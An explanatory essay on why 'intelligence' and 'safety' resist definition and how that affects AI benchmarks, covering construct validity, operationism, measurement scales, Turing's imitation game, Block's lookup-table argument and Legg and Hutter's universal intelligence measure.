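# Why "intelligence" and "safety" are hard to define, and what that does to measuring AI progress

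## How a concept is turned into a score

People who claim progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually mean that a new system is more intelligent or safer than the last one. Researchers, companies and legislators have no shared definition of either word. Developers still score systems on both, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule. People then use the scores in forecasts, company policies and laws. Psychologists have faced the same problem for more than a century because they also test for things that nobody can observe directly, and most of the terms for discussing the problem come from psychology.

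Suppose two AI systems, A and B, take two mathematics tests. On 20 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, A solves 15 and B solves 12. On 100 exercises from a linear algebra textbook, A gets 80 right and B gets 90. Assume that the answer keys are correct, that the questions were not in either system's training data, and that repeat runs give the same totals. Then A is better at these contest problems and B is better at these exercises. The results conflict only if someone treats both as measures of a single ability, such as mathematical reasoning.

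*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses olympiad problems to separate two kinds of claim. Accuracy on textbook exercises is a criterion, which anyone can check by giving the system the exercises. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, an attribute that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. The claim that a system reasons like a human expert needs far more support than a good olympiad score, because human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and some awareness of one's own thinking.

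An operational definition defines a concept by the procedure used to detect or measure it, such as defining mathematical reasoning as the share of a given set of problems solved. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for the thing of interest, as refusals of harmful requests often do for safety. Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. Construct validity is how well a score supports the claim that it measures the intended concept. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, counting the letters in a model's name gives the same result every time but doesn't measure reasoning.

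Even the reliability of the olympiad result is doubtful. Running the same 20 problems again shows only that the systems are consistent on those problems, and a different 20 might favour B. With only 20 problems, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is about 15 percentage points, as large as the gap itself. Using more problems would reduce the standard error, but it would not show what the problems measure.

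### Vague, ambiguous and contested words

"Intelligent" and "safe" are vague words, meaning that they have borderline cases. No particular number of solved problems separates an intelligent system from an unintelligent one, and no particular rate of harmful answers, whether one in a thousand or one in a million, marks where a system becomes safe. A tester can deal with this vagueness by choosing a threshold and stating what it is.

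A word is ambiguous when it has several senses, and using a separate term for each sense removes the ambiguity. "Intelligence" can mean the ability to learn new things or the ability to do things one has already learned. A system that has vast knowledge but learns nothing after its training is far more intelligent in the second sense than in the first. "Safety" can mean that a model produces no harmful text, or that nobody comes to harm through a product built on it.

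Neither cure works for an essentially contested concept. This is a concept, usually one used to praise or blame, whose proper use people keep disputing with reasons on each side. The philosopher Gallie (1956) introduced the idea in *Essentially Contested Concepts* to explain endless disputes over art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life. He asked readers to imagine a championship in a game something like skittles. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, others for swerve or spin. There are no points and no judges, and each team's supporters think their team plays best. They all agree that every one of these features matters, but they disagree about the order of importance, and no general principle settles the disagreement.

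Gallie argued that people use such a concept to praise an achievement with several parts, which they can reasonably rank in different orders. Changing circumstances can alter the achievement unpredictably, and people who use the concept know that others contest their use of it. "Intelligence" fits this analysis well, though Gallie wrote about neither it nor "safety". One person puts breadth first, another speed, another the ability to learn from a few examples, and new machines keep changing what seems impressive. "Safety" fits in part, because people weigh preventing harmful answers against human control of the system, and both against helping someone who needs information.

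Gallie also considered the objection that the supporters only imagine they are watching one game, and that "the champions" covers several concepts that nobody had reason to dispute. He answered that a dispute is about one concept if the rival uses all descend from an exemplar whose authority every side accepts, and if competition between them plausibly helps to sustain or improve the original achievement. Human beings are a fair candidate for the exemplar of intelligence, but it is harder to name one for safety. Someone thinking of aircraft engineering and someone thinking of online content moderation may not be arguing about the same thing. If so, part of their disagreement is ambiguity, and using separate words would resolve that part.

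Gallie deliberately left points out of his imagined championship. He thought a points system would be difficult and perhaps impossible to run under its other conditions, because somebody would have to decide how to weigh speed against direction. A benchmark designer has to make the same kind of decision.

### From the word to the number

The table follows the steps for two constructs, adapted from examples that Salaudeen and colleagues give. The details are illustrative.

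| Step | The choice | Mathematical reasoning | Safe medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Which everyday word to start from | "Good at mathematics" | "Safe" |
| Construct | Which attribute the word is to mean | Ability to solve unfamiliar problems | Tendency to avoid advice that could injure a patient |
| Operational definition | Which procedure stands for the attribute | Share of set problems solved | Share of answers without harmful content |
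| Tasks | Which problems or prompts, under which conditions | Olympiad problems and textbook exercises, no calculator | 500 patients' questions, all in English |
| Scoring rule | What earns a point | A correct final answer, with nothing for a partial proof | A physician's verdict of "harmless" |
| Aggregate score | How to combine the results | One average over both sets | One rate, with grave and trivial errors counted alike |

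A different choice in any row can change the result without changing the score's label. The conditions in the fourth row include the harness, the software that sets a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. A model with a calculator and the same model without one are, for scoring purposes, different systems. In the medical column, a system that makes one fatal error in 500 answers gets the same score as a system that makes one trivial error in 500.

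The last row determines whether A or B wins in the invented case. With equal weight on the two tests, A averages 77.5 per cent and B averages 75, so A wins. A leads by 15 points on the olympiad test and trails by 10 on the textbook test. If the olympiad test has weight *w* and the textbook test has weight 1 − *w*, A comes out ahead only if 15*w* is greater than 10(1 − *w*), which means *w* above 0.4. If the tester instead pools all 120 questions, A has 95 right, or 79 per cent, and B has 102, or 85 per cent. B wins because the olympiad problems are only a sixth of the pool, a weight that came from the number of questions available rather than from any argument about how much contest mathematics should count.

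### When the test is the definition

One response is to define a concept by the procedure that measures it, so that mathematical reasoning is whatever the test records. This view is called operationism, or operationalism. Its best-known statement is in the physicist Percy Bridgman's *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927): "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman had practical reasons for this view. His laboratory reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than any before, where all known gauges broke down, so he had to devise new measures before he could know what pressure he had produced.

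Length was Bridgman's main example. People measure a room with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light's round trip. For Bridgman these were strictly two concepts, because the methods differed. He accepted using one name for both if the methods agreed wherever both could be applied, but only as a practical convenience. S. S. Stevens, at Harvard, promoted the doctrine in psychology, where Edward Tolman treated hunger in rats as the time since their last feeding.

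In the invented case, an operationist would say that the two tests measure two different concepts. A leads on one and B on the other, and since the rankings disagree, there is little reason to give both concepts the same name. This view is a useful check on the temptation to infer "reasons like a mathematician" from "solves olympiad problems".

The main difficulty is that a test cannot be wrong if it defines the concept it measures. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that, on the strictest version of the view, it makes no sense to ask whether a method of measurement is valid, because it is valid by convention. A critic could not object that a model scored well by memorising answers rather than reasoning, because "reasoning" would mean only getting a high score. The philosopher Carl Hempel added that concepts would multiply without end. Every benchmark would define its own kind of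 intelligence, and there would be no reason to expect scores on one to predict scores on another. Bridgman later conceded that his famous sentence went too far when taken out of context. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists kept operational definitions as provisional tools, which specify the signs a researcher will accept for now and leave room to discover that those signs were poor.

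### What makes a test valid

When a concept means more than the test used to measure it, someone has to show that the two are connected. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with cases where no single criterion or set of tasks is acceptable as a full definition of the quality being measured. It argues that such a quality, or "construct", gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a system of laws, often only statistical, that connect constructs to one another and to things people can observe. To claim that a test measures a construct is to predict how the test's scores will relate to the rest of the network.

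They gave an example in which scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough if the tester only wants to predict sweating. But a tester who says the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. In the example, the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Anxiety, unlike ambition, explains this pattern.

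The evidence can also change the construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagined an investigator whose tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities correlate with one another but not with reaction time. The investigator concludes that intelligence is skill with words, but has to abandon that interpretation when a coloured-block puzzle, explained entirely in mime, also correlates with the first four tests. Alfred Binet's early intelligence scale had a similar history. Psychologists first valued it because it agreed with teachers' judgements. Later, when a teacher called a high-scoring child stupid, they trusted the score and looked for what had misled the teacher.

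On this account, validity is a matter of degree and can sometimes be roughly bounded. Suppose that creativity is defined as unrelated to knowledge, and that a proposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, the same calculation gives a tentative minimum of 36 per cent for the share that reflects creativity. Creativity then accounts for between 36 and 84 per cent of the reliable variation. That range is wide, but it is more informative than just calling the test "valid".

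The account requires users of a construct to accept substantially the same network, which matters a great deal when the word is contested. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, if one person takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test works will convince the first that it fails. Suppose a safety test is based on the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines to answer. The same disagreement would arise if one user thought a model was less safe because it also turned away worried patients and another did not. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the term "construct validity" is everywhere but few researchers quantify it with a network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

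In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They wanted validation research to study how the attribute produces the score, rather than look for validity in the attribute's relations with other attributes.

Memorisation again shows the difference. Suppose training a model on more text both improves its reasoning and exposes it to more published solutions. Olympiad scores could then correlate with every other sign of reasoning even if memory had supplied each correct answer, and the claim that reasoning produced the scores would be false. Cronbach and Meehl also recommended watching how people arrive at their answers, and noted that a mathematics test means something else if most errors come from misreading the question. But they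 treated this as one kind of evidence among many, whereas for Borsboom and colleagues validity depends entirely on the causal process.

The accounts disagree more sharply over whether the attribute has to exist. If a model's refusal to help with weapons and the soundness of its medical advice have unrelated causes, "safety" may not name a single attribute of the model. In that case, on the causal account, no test could be valid for it, however useful the scores. Cronbach and Meehl allowed constructs that do little more than summarise a cluster of behaviour, as long as they yield predictions that can turn out wrong. The causal account seems to describe better what people commit themselves to when they say that a test measures reasoning, but it is very demanding and is less useful to a tester who does not yet know the mechanism.

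Salaudeen and colleagues take the more common view that validity depends on both the test and the claim drawn from it. They ask, among other things, whether the tasks cover the relevant content, whether results carry over to other settings, and what consequences using the test has. An olympiad score that fails as a measure of reasoning may still support a narrower claim about contest problems.

### Why "twice as intelligent" needs more than a ranking

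Even a valid score may not support the arithmetic people do with it. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, defined measurement very broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. He then sorted scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing what they represent.

On a nominal scale, the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts. An ordinal scale gives an order, as the hardness scale for minerals does, and you can change the numbers in any way that preserves the order. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, and you can replace every value *x* with *ax* + *b*, where *a* is positive. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so you can only multiply by a constant, as when converting feet to inches.

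Saying that one score is twice another makes sense only on a ratio scale. Calendar years form an interval scale. The number 2000 is double 1000, but the Jewish calendar, which starts earlier, numbers those years roughly 5760 and 4760. They are still a thousand years apart, but the later number is no longer double the earlier one. Stevens placed intelligence lower still, on ordinal scales intended to approximate interval scales.

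A count of correct answers is on a ratio scale, but that doesn't mean the ability being tested is too. A system with 16 right answers has twice as many as a system with 8. If the test gains ten easy questions that both systems answer correctly, the counts become 26 and 18, and the ratio falls to about 1.4 even though neither system has changed.

A ranking by average score can also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the percentages in the invented case show only the order of ability on each test, cubing them all is legitimate because it preserves the order on both tests. But A had the higher average before cubing (77.5 against 75), and B has the higher average afterward.

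Stevens granted that researchers who average scores on ordinal scales often get fruitful results, and he asked for caution in the conclusions rather than a ban on averaging. Statisticians have disputed the classification itself. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that people who apply it ignore both the early criticisms and later developments in data analysis. Their objection still doesn't justify calling one system "twice as intelligent" as another. To justify that phrase, a tester would need a way to establish equal ratios of intelligence, comparable to the experiments Stevens cited in which listeners judged the ratio of loudness between two tones. A tester doesn't need such a method to say that one system solves twice as many of a given set of problems, or takes half as long to solve them.

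## What people have meant by intelligence

Psychologists have long scored people's intelligence without agreeing on what it is. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) reports that when Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen experts for a definition in 1986, each gave a different one. The *Journal of Educational Psychology* had asked leading psychologists the same question in 1921, with a similar result.

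Experts have found it easier to agree on lists of abilities than on a definition. In 1994, 52 professors signed a statement that described intelligence as an ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning. An American Psychological Association task force gave a similar list in 1996 and added adapting to the environment, but it warned that no concept of intelligence had yet been universally accepted. Gignac and Szodorai object that such lists contain examples of intelligence but no account of what the examples have in common.

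### Four kinds of definition

Most definitions of intelligence centre on solving problems, learning, reaching goals in many settings, or having the right kind of inner process. What counts as evidence of intelligence depends on which definition is used.

If intelligence is problem-solving performance, the evidence for it is the problems a person or machine gets right. The most common definition of artificial intelligence, the ability of machines to do tasks that typically need human intelligence, is based on performance. Gignac and Szodorai call this definition circular because it leaves human intelligence undefined.

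In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) warned that people mistake an intelligence test for something like a foot rule because its results are numbers. A year later, during a public quarrel over the tests that the United States army had given its recruits in the First World War, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "Intelligence is what the tests test". He meant this as a narrow starting point, to hold until further observation justified a wider definition, though people often quote it as if it settled the matter. He regretted that psychologists had not picked a more technical word, since the everyday sense of "intelligence" is much broader. For example, some competent army surgeons had scored low. Boring concluded that they had knowledge and skill, which the test was not meant to measure, and had probably acquired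 them relatively late.

Some definitions of intelligence focus on learning. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. François Chollet similarly defines it by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On these views, a single high score is weak evidence of intelligence because it doesn't show how much experience the system needed to reach it. Gignac and Szodorai object that adaptation is too broad, since skin adapts to sunlight by tanning and birds migrate partly by instinct. Wang's definition does at least exclude skin, which is not an information-processing system in any ordinary sense.

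Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some seventy definitions in 2007 and condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under this definition, the evidence for intelligence is success across varied settings, however the agent achieves it. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) point out in *On the Measure of a Model* that some people take this breadth of performance to be intelligence itself, while others take it as a sign of a hidden trait that explains the breadth. The difference matters when someone challenges a score, because a system that does everything well could lack intelligence only on the second view.

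Definitions by inner process base intelligence on how a system arrives at its answers, so two systems could give the same answers even though only one of them is intelligent.

Gignac and Szodorai propose a shared vocabulary for psychology and computer science that combines parts of these views. They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully using perceptual and cognitive processes. For artificial intelligence, they replace the person with an artificial system and the processes with computational algorithms. They specify "maximal" capacity because people don't always use the ability they have. The requirement that the goal be novel accounts for almost everything the artificial definition excludes, since they count any set of rules a computer uses to do a task as an algorithm, which includes looking up a stored answer.

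A definition without the novelty condition covers far more. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, counts a system as intelligent with respect to a concept if, given examples of the concept, it can generate more that a chosen set of judges or tests can't tell apart from the originals. A program that solves calculus problems qualifies, and so does a system that relies on memorised answers, even if neither can learn. Ng also accepts a species producing offspring as an expression of intelligence, which suggests that the definition doesn't capture what most people are arguing about.

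### Turing's replacement for the question

The mathematician Alan Turing tried to avoid a definition. He argued that if common usage determined the meaning of "think", an opinion poll could settle whether machines think, which he found absurd. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version that later writers call the Turing test, the judge has to tell a machine from a person.

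Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

Turing allowed that a machine could think and still fail his imitation game. He noted that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and that a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what people do. Failing the game therefore proves little. The game also rewards imitation for its own sake. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the answer to an addition problem comes after thirty seconds and is 100 too low, and he later explained that a machine playing the game would make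 deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

Whether a machine passes also depends on the judge. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and returning stock replies. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The philosopher Ned Block used this case to argue that what counts as thought should not depend on how gullible the interrogators are.

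### Block's machine

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, improved Turing's test before arguing against it. He removed the judge and assumed, for the sake of argument, that one could define a sensible reply without circularity. In this debate, "intelligent" means having thought or reason at all, not being more intelligent than another person or AI system.

1. Suppose that conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever.
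2. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. In principle, a very large team could list every one in which one party's replies are all sensible.
3. A simple machine could store the list. After each remark it would find the stored conversations that begin with everything typed so far, choose one at random and type its next sentence. It would then have the capacity described in step 1.
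4. The machine has no intelligence of its own, because the team thought of every reply in advance. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster".
5. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

The dispute is mostly about step 4. One objection is that Block has merely given "intelligent" a new meaning by adding a condition about how the machine works inside. He answered with the example of Jones, a chess player who takes on two grandmasters at once and seems a genius until people learn that he copies each one's moves against the other. They then withdraw their praise without feeling that they have redefined a word.

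Block also allowed that something could be intelligent without working as humans do. He imagined Martians whose behaviour matches ours but whose psychology differs, and said it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could likewise have intelligence of its own, even though people built it. His argument excludes one kind of process, but he admitted he could not say what the acceptable kinds have in common. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a direct reply to Block, contends that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. A defender of that view needs to find something wrong with the behaviour even though, by step 2, every reply is sensible.

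The best-known objection is that nobody could build the table. Block himself roughly estimated that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation uses a hundred of them, the table needs 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Choi (2026) calculates in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* that even a table covering every 100-word conversation in a 10,000-word vocabulary needs 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

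Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. A claim about what intelligence *is* fails if an unintelligent thing could meet the definition, even if physics rules that thing out. He also considered an amended definition, suggested by the work of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, that requires a system to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. This would exclude his machine, but anyone who accepted it would concede his main point, because it places a condition on the inner process.

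Block's reply refutes the definition, but it weakens the test as evidence much less. Choi argues that any finite machine that can answer every question in arithmetic must contain a procedure for working out answers, because there are infinitely many questions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same point with the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no answer for 13 × 12. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) infers that the human mind can't be a lookup table either, since people do hold such conversations. So when a real system gets through a long, unpredictable interrogation, its makers have not simply stored the conversation. As Block noted, a mixture of stored replies and Weizenbaum's tricks might still get through a short or lazy interrogation.

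### Five awkward cases

The table applies the four kinds of definition to the same cases. The verdicts follow from the definitions as described above, but few of the people who proposed those definitions discussed these examples.

| Case | Solves problems | Learns | Reaches goals in many settings | Has the right inner process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Yes, in arithmetic | No | No | Disputed |
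| Block's lookup table | Yes, in conversation | No | Only in typed conversation | No |
| Octopus | Not on tests written for people | Yes | Yes, within its habitat | Yes, if very different nervous systems can qualify |
| Person with an extraordinary memory for digits | Yes, exceptionally on digits | Yes | As well as most people | Yes, though perhaps not in the memory feat itself |
| Language model that proves theorems but fails an easy puzzle | On theorems but not on the puzzle | In training, less clearly afterwards | In many, with gaps | Unknown without a study of its mechanism |

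A definition based on process can distinguish between calculators that give the same answers. Choi compares how many independent answers a system can give with the length of its full description. A lookup table's description grows with every answer added, while an algorithm's stays the same length however large the numbers become. Choi says that a system with a fixed-length description like this "knows" its domain. An adder circuit falls in between, because adding numbers with twice as many bits takes about twice as many logic gates. It computes sums without knowing addition in Choi's sense, even when its answers are identical to an algorithm's. Choi's definition distinguishes memorising from generalising quite well, but a program that knows multiplication in this sense may be unable to do anything else.

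The "only" in the lookup table's row is open to question, because Block argued that the same method would work for a robot. Senses of limited precision can receive only finitely many sequences of stimuli in a given time, so a robot with a big enough table would reach its goals in every setting where a person could. His example therefore counts against definitions based on goals as well as against Turing's test. Anyone who accepts Legg and Hutter's wording has to call that robot intelligent or add a condition.

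Most tests of human intelligence rely on language, so researchers who study animals look instead at innovation, changes of habit and responses to novelty. These different measures make it hard to place an octopus and a person on one scale, even for someone who thinks both are intelligent.

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text. Suppose one model solves 90 of 100 tasks and fails the ten hardest, while another solves 90 and fails the ten easiest. Dhar and colleagues argue that their identical average leaves out what a user most needs to know, because the two models will perform very differently if the mix of tasks changes. They hold that generality requires a system's successes to be concentrated on the easier tasks and to fall away as tasks get harder. By that standard, the model that proves theorems and fails the puzzle has an irregular profile. Ng would say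 only that it is intelligent about theorems and not about such puzzles.

The failure might also be weaker evidence than it seems. A person who gets an easy puzzle wrong through inattention still has the capacity to solve it, and a model might succeed with different instructions. AI researchers use "capability" for what a system can do when people prompt and equip it well, as opposed to what it tends to do. A definition of intelligence as maximal capacity is about capability, but a user who has to rely on the model's first answer has good reason to care about the tendency instead.

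### Ability and what has been taught

Psychologists distinguish intelligence from achievement, which is what someone has mastered in a particular field through instruction or practice. A bar examination tests achievement, because candidates have studied the law it covers. An intelligence test is supposed to present problems that the person has not practised. Scores on the two are correlated, but according to Gignac and Szodorai they share less than half their variance.

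Practice can raise a score on a memory test without improving the general memory that the test is meant to indicate. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after one hearing. Two college students raised their spans to 68 and 82 with about 250 hours of practice, and the student who had reached 68 got to 106 after another 350 hours. But other research on such training found that it did not improve memory for letters, and that practice with digits on a screen did not help with spoken ones.

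Even in people, intelligence is hard to separate from achievement. Gignac and Szodorai illustrate fair scoring in an intelligence test with a question about the meaning of "ambiguous", a word people have to learn. They also say that one well-known set of achievement tests would be better described as an IQ test, because people may not have studied what is in it. Whether a test measures achievement therefore depends partly on what the person taking it has studied.

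A language model learns from a vast body of text, and outsiders seldom know exactly what was in it. A question with new wording can still resemble thousands of worked examples. Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that the evidence supported artificial achievement, and perhaps expertise, more than artificial intelligence, because developers often train systems on material that the tests cover. Under their operational definition of intelligence, the test-taker should ideally not even know what type of question to expect. By that standard, an olympiad medallist who has trained for years on old papers is also showing achievement, though few people would accept that the medallist is showing nothing more.

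Studying the material is also different from memorising the answers. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The model first memorised the examples, then learned a general procedure for computing the answer, and later lost the memorised components. A tester who knows only that a model has seen similar problems therefore can't tell whether a correct answer comes from memorisation or a general method, and needs problems on which the two would give different results.

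### The complaint that the bar keeps moving

AI developers often complain that sceptics change the definition of intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Turing described an early form of this in 1950. He wrote that critics would grant that machines could do everything mentioned so far, but insist that none would ever do some further thing, such as have a sense of humour, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream or learn from experience. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, each built for a very limited purpose. He also noticed that explaining how a machine could do one of these things made little impression, because people thought any mechanical method "really rather base".

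Elaine Rich defined artificial intelligence as the study of how to make computers do things that people, at the moment, do better. Under that definition, a task stops being part of the field once machines do it better than people, so what counts as artificial intelligence must change as machines improve.

Sceptics reply that when a machine passes a test, this can show that the test was a poor proxy for intelligence. Chess seemed a good sign of intelligence because people who excel at it can usually do much else that takes thought. But when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it could do nothing except play chess, so the inference from chess to wider ability failed for machines. On this view, people who then dropped chess as a test had learned something about the test. Cronbach and Meehl's imagined investigator similarly gave up the idea that intelligence was skill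 with words.

That reply is sometimes right, but it is too easy if the sceptic can give it every time a machine passes a test. It is stronger when the sceptic explains what the old test missed and names another task the machine should fail as a result. Someone who thinks a chess program only replays stored games can ask it to play from a random starting position, and should give up that explanation if it plays well. The objection that a machine is "only a mechanism" doesn't predict any failure, and it would apply equally to brains if they are mechanisms too. Block's argument avoids this problem because he objected to one particular process and explained why.

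In some of these disputes, the two sides held different standards from the start and neither changed them. A developer who defines intelligence by performance reports a high score, and a sceptic who always meant learning from little experience is unimpressed. They would have discovered the difference sooner if each had written down before the test what they would conclude from a pass. People can also come to describe machines as intelligent more readily. Turing expected that by the end of the twentieth century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. But he also argued against using opinion polls to settle whether machines think, and by the same reasoning this change in how people talk would not show that they do.

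## Mathematical definitions of intelligence and what they leave open

A formula could remove the vagueness and ambiguity of the word "intelligence", because everyone who applies it to the same system should get the same result. But the formulas computer scientists have proposed require someone to first choose a programming language, a range of tasks or a set of judges, and people who disagreed about the word can also disagree about that choice.

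### Universal intelligence

The best-known formula comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who wanted a single scale for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. They took their own phrase about achieving goals in a wide range of environments and turned each part of it into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
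- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess, which answers each action with an observation and a numerical reward. The rewards define the goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.
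- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward people for following it. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the first four numbers just as well and gives 58 for the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

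By this measure Deep Blue has very little intelligence, because it only plays chess. It ranks below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked and usually repeats the best one. Legg and Hutter were unsure how people would score. They noted that much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might do about as well as people.

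No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition doesn't have to be a test, and compared intelligence with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. They thought it better to define the concept as strongly as possible and then look for better tests, whereas operationism defines a concept by its test.

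### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. In the formula, that language is set by a "reference machine", which is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) illustrates the effect with Lisp and Prolog. Lisp describes lists compactly, so a reference machine like Lisp would give more weight to environments built from lists. One like Prolog would give more weight to environments with logical rules.

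This can change a ranking. Suppose agents X and Y earn the same rewards in all but two environments.

| | X's reward | Y's reward | Weight on the first machine | Weight on the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/32 (5 bits) |
| Second environment | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1/32 (5 bits) | 1/8 (3 bits) |

On the first machine, these environments add 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119, to Y's score and 0.2/8 + 0.9/32, or about 0.053, to X's, so Y is more intelligent. On the second machine, the totals are swapped and X is more intelligent, although both agents behave the same way on both machines.

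Changing the universal machine changes a string's Kolmogorov complexity by no more than a constant, because any universal machine can run another's programs with the help of a fixed-length translating program. If the translators are 20 bits long, the complexity of a million-bit string hardly changes. But 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, and the environments with the shortest descriptions have the most weight. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a change of machine can change agents' relative intelligence, though they also listed objectivity among their measure's properties.

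*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved how large the effect can be. It studied AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had designed earlier, which considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence if the agent and the measure use the same reference machine, but its score can fall arbitrarily close to the minimum if they use different ones. The scorer can also pick a machine on which a given AIXI gets almost 0 while some other agent gets almost 1. Any rule of behaviour that a program can carry out, even doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine.

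Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI can score almost 0 by constructing an environment in which AIXI's first action brings zero reward forever and any other first action brings full reward forever. They then choose a machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. To make AIXI itself behave badly, they build it on a machine that leaves AIXI almost certain that departing from some fixed rule will bring zero reward forever. As long as the rule still yields reasonably high reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never learns that this belief is false. If the rule gets only a third of the bits in a sequence right, AIXI predicts them less well than random guessing would.

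### Natural machines and practical tests

Leike and Hutter called these machines unnatural, and an obvious reply is to allow only natural ones. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But it is hard to say which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to settle this in 2010 by supposing that universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter translators more likely. He looked for a stable long-run distribution over the machines, but none exists.

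Another proposal is to require a short translator between the chosen machine and a standard one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this only replaces the choice of a machine with the choice of a standard machine. The requirement may also exclude few machines. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine that makes AIXI obey a fixed rule until AIXI's expected reward falls to 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction, however, gets longer as the rule gets more complicated.

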